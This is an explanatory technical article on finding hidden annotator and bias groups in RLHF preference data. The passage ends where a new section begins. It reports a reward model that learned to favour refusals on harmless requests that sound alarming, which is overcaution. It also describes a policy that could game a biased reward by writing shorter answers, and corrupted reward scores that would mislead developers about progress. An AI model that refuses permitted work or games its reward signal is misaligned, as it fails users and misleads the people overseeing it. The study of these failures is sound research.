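# Inferring hidden preference groups when annotator and bias labels are missing

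## Preference groups and why their labels are missing

Inferring hidden preference groups means taking a large set of human choices between pairs of texts and finding groups of choices that follow different rules, when no labels show which group each choice belongs to. The problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of fitting a language model to what people want. People compare a language model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those comparisons, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. Errors in the second model affect the language model too, and can become larger there. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier measurements, reports that RLHF turns a slight preference for long answers in the data into a dramatic one in the finished model.

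### Pairs, rewards and the Bradley-Terry model

The unit of the data is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label saying which response the annotator chose. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. A reward model is a function $r(x,y)$ that gives a response a score. To link scores to choices, nearly everyone in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, write it as

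$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair wrongly, gives 0.12. Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, because the probability depends only on the difference.

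Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently the one with the smallest average negative log-likelihood over the $n$ pairs:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

A pair with margin 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, a pair with margin 0 adds 0.69, and a pair with margin −2 adds 2.13.

These formulas use the same $r$ for every pair and every annotator. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the standard method treats each label as a noisy sample of a single stable preference, and treats disagreement between annotators as the noise. Real data can depart from these assumptions because the pairs differ or because the annotators do.

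### Groups of pairs

A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the reward is meant to measure. Length is the standard example. Wang and colleagues cite counts showing that the longer response is chosen 56 to 63% of the time across open preference datasets. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a language model applying the rule "prefer the longer response" matched 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people.

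A pair is bias-aligned when the spurious feature points to the chosen response and bias-conflicting when it points to the rejected one. On these figures, roughly four pairs in ten are bias-conflicting for length. The same pair can be bias-aligned for one feature and bias-conflicting for another, as when the chosen response is longer but more plainly formatted. A bias-aligned label can also be correct, since the longer answer is often the better one. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the problem as attributes that "predict labels without tracking response quality".

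RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, was built to contain both groups. It starts from pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. A language model rewrote each response to give three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. The test set pairs every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one. In the Easy split the correct response has the richer style, in the Hard split the incorrect one does, and in the Normal split the styles match. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset and measured 87.6% accuracy on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. The splits draw on the same source pairs, so most of the 45-point gap between Easy and Hard must come from style. Accuracy on the bias-conflicting pairs, which make up the Hard split, is below chance. A mild imbalance of this kind in training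 data can evidently make a model rely heavily on style.

### Groups of people

The other kind of hidden group is the annotator type, a class of annotators who share one reward function. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a model asked to explain a technical concept. Some users prefer a concise definition and others a long explanation with examples, and neither preference is an error.

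Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put this into symbols. Let $u$ be the hidden type, $\eta(u)$ the share of labels that come from it, and $p_u$ the probability that an annotator of that type prefers response A to response B. The frequency in the pooled data is then the weighted average

$$p = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u .$$

Suppose that 80% of annotators choose A with probability 0.9 and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.2. The pooled frequency is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. A reward model that predicts A with probability $q$ has an expected loss of $-0.76\log q - 0.24\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.76$. More data only brings the estimate closer to 0.76, which is wrong for both groups. This value understates how often the majority chooses A, and it implies that the minority prefers A when they usually reject it.

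The fit does not average the rewards either. The majority's reward difference between A and B is 2.20 and the minority's is −1.39, for a weighted mean of 1.48, but the fitted difference is 1.15. The two differ because the fit averages the groups' choice probabilities, and the logistic function that turns reward differences into probabilities is nonlinear. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states the problem generally: nobody can learn the population's expected reward from comparisons that lack annotator IDs.

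Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that this kind of error remains however flexible the single reward function is. The error was visible in a model that Chakraborty and colleagues tuned on a mix of labels, 80% favouring positive film reviews and 20% favouring short ones. The model wrote positive reviews but ignored the preference for brevity.

### Worst-group accuracy and group-robust training

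Average accuracy hides all this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The measure became familiar through image classification. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, mostly matching the bird to its habitat. Bird type and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. An ordinary classifier reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

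Their remedy changes what training minimizes. Ordinary training lowers the average loss; group-robust training lowers the largest group loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, write the preference version with the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\min_r \; \max_{g} \; L(r; D_g),$$

where $D_g$ holds the pairs of group $g$. They apply the idea to a method that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Their algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws a pair, raises the weight of that pair's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high accumulated loss therefore pull harder.

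Group-robust training can fail to help when a network can fit every training image perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues found that such a network already has almost no loss on any group, which leaves almost nothing to reduce in the group with the largest loss. On a dataset of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary and group-robust training. Adding a strong penalty on large weights to group-robust training raised it to 86.7%.

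The objective's effect also depends on which kind of group it protects. With bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs, a reward model that scored correctness and ignored length could rank both groups well, and giving more weight to the worse-off group moves the model towards that solution. No such solution exists when two annotator types disagree about the same pair. In the 80/20 example, the ordinary fit gives the majority a loss of 0.39 and the minority a loss of 1.20. The group-robust fit raises the majority's loss and lowers the minority's to 0.69 each by predicting A with probability 0.5, so the reward model no longer ranks either response above the other. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance.

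In both cases the maximum is over $g$, and computing $L(r; D_g)$ requires knowing which pairs belong to $D_g$. Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example has a group label, but they don't assume labels at test time. Ramesh and colleagues add the group to the prompt.

### What preference datasets record

Most preference data does not record which preference group each annotator belongs to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list what an analyst typically gets, which is the prompt, the candidate responses and the preference label, often with a timestamp, but annotator IDs only unreliably. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public datasets that differ considerably in what else they provide. HH, an early dataset of helpful and harmless answers, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, but the release does not identify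 who made each comparison. PRISM includes this information, with a median of 19 comparisons per annotator, but only one annotator saw each prompt. The paper's own Community Alignment dataset has 3,603 annotators with a median of 67 comparisons each, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts.

Annotator IDs are of little use unless the same annotator labels more than one comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes this problem in MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators. Drawing comparisons at random for a smaller training set could leave many annotators with very few labels or just one, so the experimenters sampled annotators instead, keeping all of each annotator's labels.

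Some preference datasets have several labels per pair. MultiPref has four, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). In the Reddit summarization data, most comparisons have a single label, and only 3,217 pairs remained when the experimenters required at least two. Repeated labels show how divided people are on a pair, but finding out whether the same people agree with each other on other pairs also requires annotator IDs.

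Not every disagreement between labels reflects a difference between people. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same response pairs again after three days, and they favoured the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. People who pick their favoured response 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would be expected to match their earlier choices at that rate. The sample is small and includes slight preferences, which were less stable than strong ones. Still, a method that attributes all disagreement to different types of annotator will find too many types. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels express no underlying preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that a person under sustained strain may come to reward different things, in which case pooled data would average over annotators' states as well as types.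 They offer this as a hypothesis and have not yet measured it.

The responses can also hide differences in annotators' values, because annotators cannot show those differences when every option leans the same way. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from 21 language models, and in 60 to 80% of cases the set had no answer expressing traditional values, or none stressing economic and physical security.

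### Why the group labels are absent

Some group labels are easy to compute. Anyone who suspects a length bias can use a script to count words and group the pairs by length. Labels are harder to get for features that nobody thought of when the data was collected, or that a script can't measure. One example is agreement with the user's own beliefs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that this is among the most predictive features of human preference, but somebody had to suspect it before they could look for it. Even when metadata is plentiful, it is often unclear which column should define the groups, as Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) observe in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*.

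For groups of people, privacy is a further obstacle. Creager and colleagues note that sensitive attributes may be impossible to collect, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* adds that group membership can be ambiguous or proprietary. Cost is also an obstacle for both kinds of group. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) give the example of detecting toxic comments, where models wrongly link certain demographic groups with toxicity. Labelling the groups requires marking every identity mentioned in each comment.

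Merging datasets removes labels that once existed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as the work of multiple stakeholders, combining paid annotation with consumer usage. Shen and colleagues train on one such collection, preference-700K, which pools pairs from several sources. They also remove labels deliberately, using HelpSteer2, which rates responses on separate attributes, including correctness and verbosity. They turn each attribute's ratings into pairs and mix all the pairs together, so a response might win one comparison for being correct and another for being wordy, with no label showing which attribute decided each comparison.

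### What each family of methods needs

Each method for inferring groups uses something else in place of the missing label. *Just Train Twice* and *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* were developed for classification, where a first model's errors are misclassified examples. For a reward model, the equivalent errors are preference pairs with a negative margin. The methods of Chakraborty and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues were designed for preferences.

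| Family of methods | What the data must contain | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Group-robust training (Sagawa and colleagues; Ramesh and colleagues) | A group label on every training pair | The definition of the groups |
| Upweighting a first model's errors (Liu and colleagues) | Pairs, and a small validation set with group labels | An upweighting factor and a stopping time for the first model, both tuned on the validation set |
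| Inferring environments (Creager and colleagues) | Pairs | A reference model that relies on the spurious feature |
| Clustering annotators (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Pairs with annotator IDs, several per annotator | The number of types |
| Mixtures of reward models (Shen and colleagues) | Pairs; a few examples with context to adapt the mixture to a user | The number of reward models |

Some methods related to the last two families skip the reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how Chidambaram and colleagues train a separate language model policy for each inferred type using expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating group membership and refitting one model per group. They argue that two-way choices alone can make the types impossible to tell apart, so annotators should give richer feedback, such as ternary comparisons.

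## Upweighting the pairs a first reward model gets wrong

When group labels are missing, a reward model's mistakes can be used to roughly infer them. A reward model that relies on length ranks most bias-aligned pairs correctly and many bias-conflicting pairs wrongly, so the pairs it gets wrong can be treated as bias-conflicting. A second reward model can then be trained with more weight on those pairs.

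### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu et al., 2021) introduced the simplest form of this idea, for image and text classifiers. Yaghoobzadeh et al. (2019), Utama et al. (2020) and Nam et al. (2020) had already used a first model's performance to guide the training of a second. In Learning from Failure, Nam et al.'s method, the two models train side by side, a special loss steers the first towards easy examples, and the example weights change throughout. Just Train Twice instead trains the first model in the ordinary way, stops early, and sets the example weights once before training the second.

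Only the loss has to change for preference pairs. Train a first reward model $r_1$ on all the pairs for $T$ steps with the Bradley-Terry loss. Then collect its error set, the pairs with a negative margin:

$$E = \{\, i : r_1(x_i,y_i^+) - r_1(x_i,y_i^-) < 0 \,\}.$$

Finally, train a second reward model $r$ to minimize

$$-\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big) \;-\; \sum_{i \notin E} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

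The factor $\lambda$ is the number of times each pair in the error set counts, so $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary training. In practice, copying those pairs $\lambda$ times into the training data is enough. Creager and colleagues split the data in a similar way, into what they call environments, but use the split differently in the second stage.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four classification tasks, each with a known spurious feature. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is negation words, which often appear in contradictions. The figures below are worst-group accuracies.

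| Task | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group-robust training, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces (blond or not) | Gender | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a demographic group | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The average gain over ordinary training is 16.2 points, and the method closes 75% of the gap to training with group labels. It loses some average accuracy, ending up 4.2 points below the best method on each task. Liu and colleagues tuned every method for worst-group accuracy, including ordinary training, which may be why their Waterbirds baseline is higher than Sagawa and colleagues'. They also note that on toxic comments, balancing the two classes does about as well as group-robust training.

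The method needs group labels on the validation set, where the experimenters choose $T$ and $\lambda$. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on the faces, below the table's figures for ordinary training. Results were as good with only 119 labelled validation images on Waterbirds and 993 on the faces as with the full sets, but labelling even 119 images requires knowing what the spurious feature is.

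### What the error set contains

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land. These images made up only 19.1% of the error set, but that is 16 times their share of the training data. Judging from Liu and colleagues' figures, about half of the error set were waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model missed these images because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the data. The waterbirds on water still helped, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

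Preference pairs have no rarer class, because swapping the order of the two responses swaps the label, so "first" and "second" can be made equally common. A reward model's error set should therefore not contain pairs it got wrong just because their class is rare, though it does contain other kinds of unwanted pairs.

In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. This suggests that the mix of groups in the error set matters much more than the particular images, so Just Train Twice is roughly a way of reweighting groups. The approximation is good when the examples a model gets wrong resemble the rest of their group, which is less likely when many of those examples are mislabeled.

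Keeping the error set fixed also matters. When the experimenters recomputed it from the second model's errors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs (passes through the data), 72.1% with updates every 20, and 88.6% with updates every 50. They leave the reason for these differences open.

Results on RM-Bench hint at which pairs a reward model gets wrong. The 9-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained got 12.4% of the bias-aligned Easy pairs wrong and 57.6% of the bias-conflicting Hard ones. At those rates, about three quarters of the errors would be bias-conflicting in a dataset with six bias-aligned pairs for every four bias-conflicting ones. The share would probably be lower in real training data, because RM-Bench exaggerates the differences in style and has far cleaner labels.

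### A worked example with wrong labels

Suppose the longer response is better in 7,000 of 10,000 pairs, and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. Of those 7,000 pairs, 6,300 are correctly labeled for the longer response and 700 are wrongly labeled for the shorter one. Of the other 3,000, 2,700 are correctly labeled for the shorter response and 300 are wrongly labeled for the longer one.

A first model that uses only length always picks the longer response. It disagrees with the label on 2,700 + 700 = 3,400 pairs, which form the error set. The error set excludes the 300 pairs wrongly labelled in favour of the longer response, because the model picks the same wrong response as the annotator.

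Upweighting the error set by 5 makes it count for 17,000 pairs, while the rest of the data counts for 6,600, for a total of 23,600. Wrong labels count for 5 × 700 + 300 = 3,800, so their share of the weight rises from 10% to 16%. The share of the weight on pairs where the annotator chose the shorter response rises from 34% to 72%. A second model that used only length would now pick the shorter response every time, so the length bias has reversed. A factor of 6,600 / 3,400, or about 1.9, would give the two sets equal weight and put 13% of the weight on wrong labels.

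A second model that can also judge quality does better, though it doesn't escape the effect. Consider all pairs of one kind, and let $p$ be the share of their labels that favour the longer response. A flexible model minimizes the weighted loss by predicting the longer response with a probability $q$ that satisfies

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\lambda .$$

The left-hand side is the longer response's reward minus the shorter one's. Upweighting lowers this difference by $\log\lambda$ for every kind of pair, which is 1.61 when the factor is 5. The better response's lead therefore shrinks from 2.20 to 0.59 when it is the longer one and grows from 2.20 to 3.81 when it is the shorter one. The model still ranks both kinds of pair correctly, but when two responses are equally good, it now predicts that annotators choose the shorter one 83% of the time. A language model trained on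 this reward could therefore raise its score just by writing shorter responses.

Even the balancing factor leaves a penalty of 0.66 on length. Longer responses are better more often in this dataset, and balancing removes this legitimate part of the correlation along with the spurious part. A second model that judged quality perfectly would have no length bias under ordinary training, so any factor above 1 would give it one. The best factor depends on how much the second model would otherwise rely on length. Nobody knows that beforehand, so the labelled validation set is very important for choosing the factor.

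In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land are about 1% of the training images, so only a large upweighting factor gives that group any influence. In preference data, pairs that conflict with the length bias are so common that a modest factor is enough for them to outweigh the rest.

### Stopping time and size of the first model

The example assumed that the first model had learned only about length. Its errors would be different earlier or later in training. The table shows the same 10,000 pairs at four idealized stages of training, with an upweighting factor of 5 throughout.

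| State of the first model | Errors | Wrong labels among them | Weight on wrong labels | Weight on pairs where the shorter response was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, guesses at random | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 34% |
| Reads only length | 3,400 | 700 | 16% | 72% |
| Judges quality perfectly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 36% | 44% |
| Has memorized every label | 0 | 0 | 10% | 34% |

Upweighting changes nothing at the first and last stages. At the third stage it does harm, because every pair in the error set is mislabeled. It helps only around the second stage, when the first model has learned the spurious feature but little else. Real models pass through mixtures of these stages, and different pairs reach them at different times.

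Liu and colleagues varied the first model's training on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 epochs and found that worst-group accuracy was high only between about 40 and 60. They say that nobody yet understands well why models stopped early rely on spurious features so consistently.

Making the first model larger has a similar effect to training it longer, since a larger network can memorize more. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, point out that large networks reach zero training error on data like Waterbirds, so they must have memorized the minority examples. Those examples are then missing from the error set. They avoid inferring groups by training a network on one part of the data without group labels, then refitting only its last layer on another part that has them.

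Two-stage methods are also fragile. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) warn in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* that the number of first-stage epochs is crucial, that settings need checking on every new dataset, and that a failed first stage spoils the second.

For reward models the window, if there is one, must be narrow. According to *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a commercial language model, reward models memorize so heavily that their performance collapses on a second pass over the same data. They are commonly trained for only one pass, so a first reward model would have to stop partway through it, before seeing some of the pairs. Its errors on the unseen pairs would include every kind of mistake it makes on new data, while its errors on the pairs it had trained on would already reflect some memorization. Training two first models on separate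 halves of the data, and collecting each one's errors on the other half, would treat all pairs the same way, because neither model would be tested on pairs it had trained on.

### How much wrong labels matter

In image classification, error-based weighting can react badly to label noise. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) compared debiasing methods on a dataset of coloured digits in which 1% of the images had random labels. Learning from Failure collapsed after a few iterations and never recovered, while the other methods tolerated the noise. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) compared several methods that emphasize the examples a biased model gets wrong. As the share of wrong labels grew, all but one did worse than ordinary training.

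Preference labels contain much more than 1% noise. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on the HH dataset and infers that 10 to 15% of the labels are wrong. Wu also tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty participants chose between two responses and then explained their choice. On 200 trials, the page showed the rejected response as the one they had picked, and participants failed to notice in 91% of these trials.

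Wu then measured how wrong labels affect reward models. He swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10, 20, 30 or 50% of 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. The average margin shrank much faster. It halved at about 16% swaps in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one, so the larger model tolerated more noise.

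The reward models trained on corrupted labels also relied more on response length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 without swaps, 0.22 at both 10% and 20% swaps, and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15 because the scores had shrunk towards zero, but the correlation between the ranks of length and reward was highest there, at 0.39. Wu contrasts this 0.39 with the 0.16, although only the 0.39 is a rank correlation.

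The result at 50% is odd because labels swapped at that rate contain no information about length or anything else. The ordering by length must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the pretrained network on which the reward model was built. Plausibly, a reward model learns less about quality from noisy labels, so its ranking depends more on tendencies it had from the start.

If error-based upweighting raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 16%, that rise alone would probably not add much length bias, since the correlation was the same at 10% and 20% swaps. The direction of the upweighted errors matters more. Wu's swaps were random with respect to length, whereas all 700 wrong labels in the worked example's error set favour the shorter response.

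The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs have them. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller reward model's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as with 50% random swaps. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed the ranking on 23%. If annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, tests with random swaps understate the effect of those mistakes. A first model is also likely to get many of the same close pairs wrong.

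Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. At 50% swaps, the picks were no better than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

### Finding pairs where text shortcuts fail

Nobody appears to have published a test of Just Train Twice itself on text preference pairs. The most similar method is for multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Devil Is in the Details* that these models often ignore the image. They trained and tested reward models without the images, and on data like the training data, these were on average only 1.2 points less accurate than ordinary models.

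They used three datasets, which came about in different ways:

- VLFeedback has 79,258 training instructions, with preferences from the language model GPT-4V.
- POVID has 16,336, and its rejected responses are correct answers with false details added.
- RLHF-V has 5,265, and its preferences come from people correcting the errors in a model's answers.

The shortcuts also differ across datasets. The chosen response is the longer one in 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a preference for brevity learned on POVID would mislead a model on the other two. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 91.4% accuracy on test pairs from the dataset it was trained on, but 68.1% across the six combinations where training and test data came from different datasets. The model trained on POVID scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, which is below chance.

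The remedy is to train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and to weight each pair by how badly the text-only model does on it. Let $\ell_i$ be the main model's Bradley-Terry loss on pair $i$ and $\ell_i^{\text{text}}$ the text-only model's loss. The main model minimizes the average of $w_i\,\ell_i$, where

$$w_i = \frac{\ell_i^{\text{text}}}{\ell_i^{\text{text}} + \ell_i}.$$

The weight is held constant when the main model updates, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing the weights. Suppose the main model is undecided on a pair, with a margin of 0. The weight is 0.15 if the text-only model ranks the pair correctly with a margin of 2, and 0.75 if it ranks the pair wrongly with a margin of −2. Developers discard the text-only model after training.

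Learning from Failure uses the same ratio, but with a classifier biased by its loss function instead of a model that isn't given the image. The ratio emphasizes wrong labels less than a fixed factor does. When both models rank a mislabelled pair wrongly by the same margin, the weight is 0.5, well below the maximum, whereas Just Train Twice would give that pair the full factor. However, Learning from Failure collapses at 1% noise, which shows that the ratio alone gives little protection against wrong labels.

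The new weights raised average accuracy across datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% but lowered it within datasets from 91.4% to 90.2%. Li and colleagues also found that the ordinary reward model was 39.5 points less accurate on pairs the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. The new method narrowed this gap in all six combinations.

The reweighted models were also better at choosing answers. Li and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 answers on three benchmarks, and the reweighted models did better than ordinary ones in all nine combinations of training set and benchmark. On MM-Vet, a test of visual skills, answers picked by an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V scored 39.9, lower than the 43.4 for answers taken without selection. Answers picked by the reweighted model scored 44.5.

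Several further experiments rule out simpler explanations:

- **Model size.** The method added 6.4 points across datasets for a 2-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for 4 billion and 10.4 for 8 billion.
- **Data size.** Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered the ordinary model's accuracy on the other datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%, so a shortage of data does not explain the poor transfer.
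- **Image detail.** Splitting images into more pieces helped somewhat, but going from 6 to 12 pieces barely reduced the reliance on text.
- **Length.** Text-only models stayed accurate on test sets balanced for length, so they were using other cues as well.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the weighting rule. Li and colleagues do not compare it with a fixed upweighting factor, or with a first model that is given the image but whose training is stopped early. The results support giving more weight to the pairs a text-only model gets wrong, but they don't show that this formula is the best way to do it.

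The method avoids the two settings to which Just Train Twice is sensitive. It has no upweighting factor, and it doesn't need early stopping because the first model receives no images, however long it trains. However, it requires knowing in advance that the shortcut lies in the text. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the text-only model with one restricted in some other way to target a different shortcut. For a text reward model, the first model could read the responses but not the prompt. It could then learn preferences for length and formatting but could not check whether a response answers the question. It would also learn some legitimate signs of quality, such as clear writing, and the weights would then discourage the final model from using them.

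### Patterning: weights from a labelled benchmark

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) calls reward modelling an ideal testbed for weighting preference pairs, because preference data is noisy, comes from diverse sources and is often judged by language models. Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a method called patterning on text reward models. It uses a benchmark's splits as group labels instead of relying on a first model's errors.

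They began with a reward model trained in the ordinary way on 74,508 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset. Next they sampled many slightly altered versions of the model that still fit the data well, and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. If the versions that do better on some pair also tend to do better on the Hard split, then giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard. The covariance of the two losses measures the strength of this link. Wang and colleagues collect the estimates in a matrix $\hat\chi$, with a row for each split and a column for each pair, and set the weight of pair $j$ to

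$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j .$$

Here $d\mu$ lists the desired changes in the three losses, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reweighting. The pseudo-inverse of the matrix, $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$, converts the desired changes into the smallest reweighting that should produce them. The main experiment used $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$ to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. The formula gives a negative weight for 5.3% of the pairs. The experimenters swapped the labels of those pairs and used the absolute value of the weight.

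Retraining with these weights raised accuracy on Hard by 14.2 points, to 56.6%, and lowered it on Easy by 14.0 points, to 73.6%. Accuracy became more even across styles, but overall RM-Bench accuracy barely changed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 1.4 points. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat questions but stayed at 29% on code.

The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these, the reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Its accuracy on the Easy version of this category fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, close to guessing.

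Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause of the accuracy loss. They found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen response was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had their labels swapped, which trains the model to prefer the refusal. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the accuracy loss shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and there was still a gain of 14.6 points on Hard.

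In these pairs a long answer rightly beat a short refusal, so they were bias-aligned and correctly labelled, like most of the 6,600 pairs outside the error set in the worked example. A weighting scheme based only on whether style agrees with the label cannot distinguish them from pairs where length won unfairly. Finer group labels, with a separate target for each of five subject areas, limited the drop in accuracy on alarming but harmless requests to 1.7 points on Easy. The gain on Hard was then 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

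Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that produced a reversal like the one in the worked example. They weighted pairs only by the difference in length, lowering the weight when the chosen response was longer, and matched the scale of the weights to patterning's. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0% and Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 46.3%. The reward model switched from favouring elaborate responses to favouring plain ones, and it lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. They did not tune the strength of the weighting, so a weaker version might have worked better.

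The weights were partly reusable. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points on models from the same family with 2 and 27 billion parameters, respectively, but by only 2.8 points on a model from another family. Reuse matters because computing the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors.

The headline gain should be discounted somewhat, because the experimenters used RM-Bench both to define the weights and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The gain is also modest compared with what better data can achieve. Wang and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 million curated pairs reaches 93.5% on Hard.

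### When the spurious feature is already known

To correct for length bias, developers can balance the data directly without training a first model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines length-balanced sampling with a loss term that captures the effect of length, so that the rest of the reward can reflect quality.

Direct balancing has the same weakness as upweighting. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which length balancing lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also cites evidence that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect. That paper's target is only that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same. The second model in the worked example misses this target even with the balancing factor,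 because it still has a penalty of 0.66.

On preference data, Just Train Twice is mainly useful for a spurious feature that people can recognize but a script can't, such as agreement with the user's own beliefs. Annotators could mark a few hundred validation pairs, and the first model's errors would serve as a guess for the rest. If a script can detect the feature, it can label the training pairs as easily as the validation pairs, and the first model's errors add nothing. If nobody has thought of the feature, there is no validation set for choosing the stopping time or the upweighting factor. Liu and colleagues name this as an open problem for their method and for many others that don't use group labels in training.

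## Inferring environments from a biased reference model

Just Train Twice uses a first model's errors to weight training examples. Environment inference also starts from a biased first model, but uses it to divide the data into environments, then trains a second model to rely on patterns that hold in all of them.

### Invariant learning

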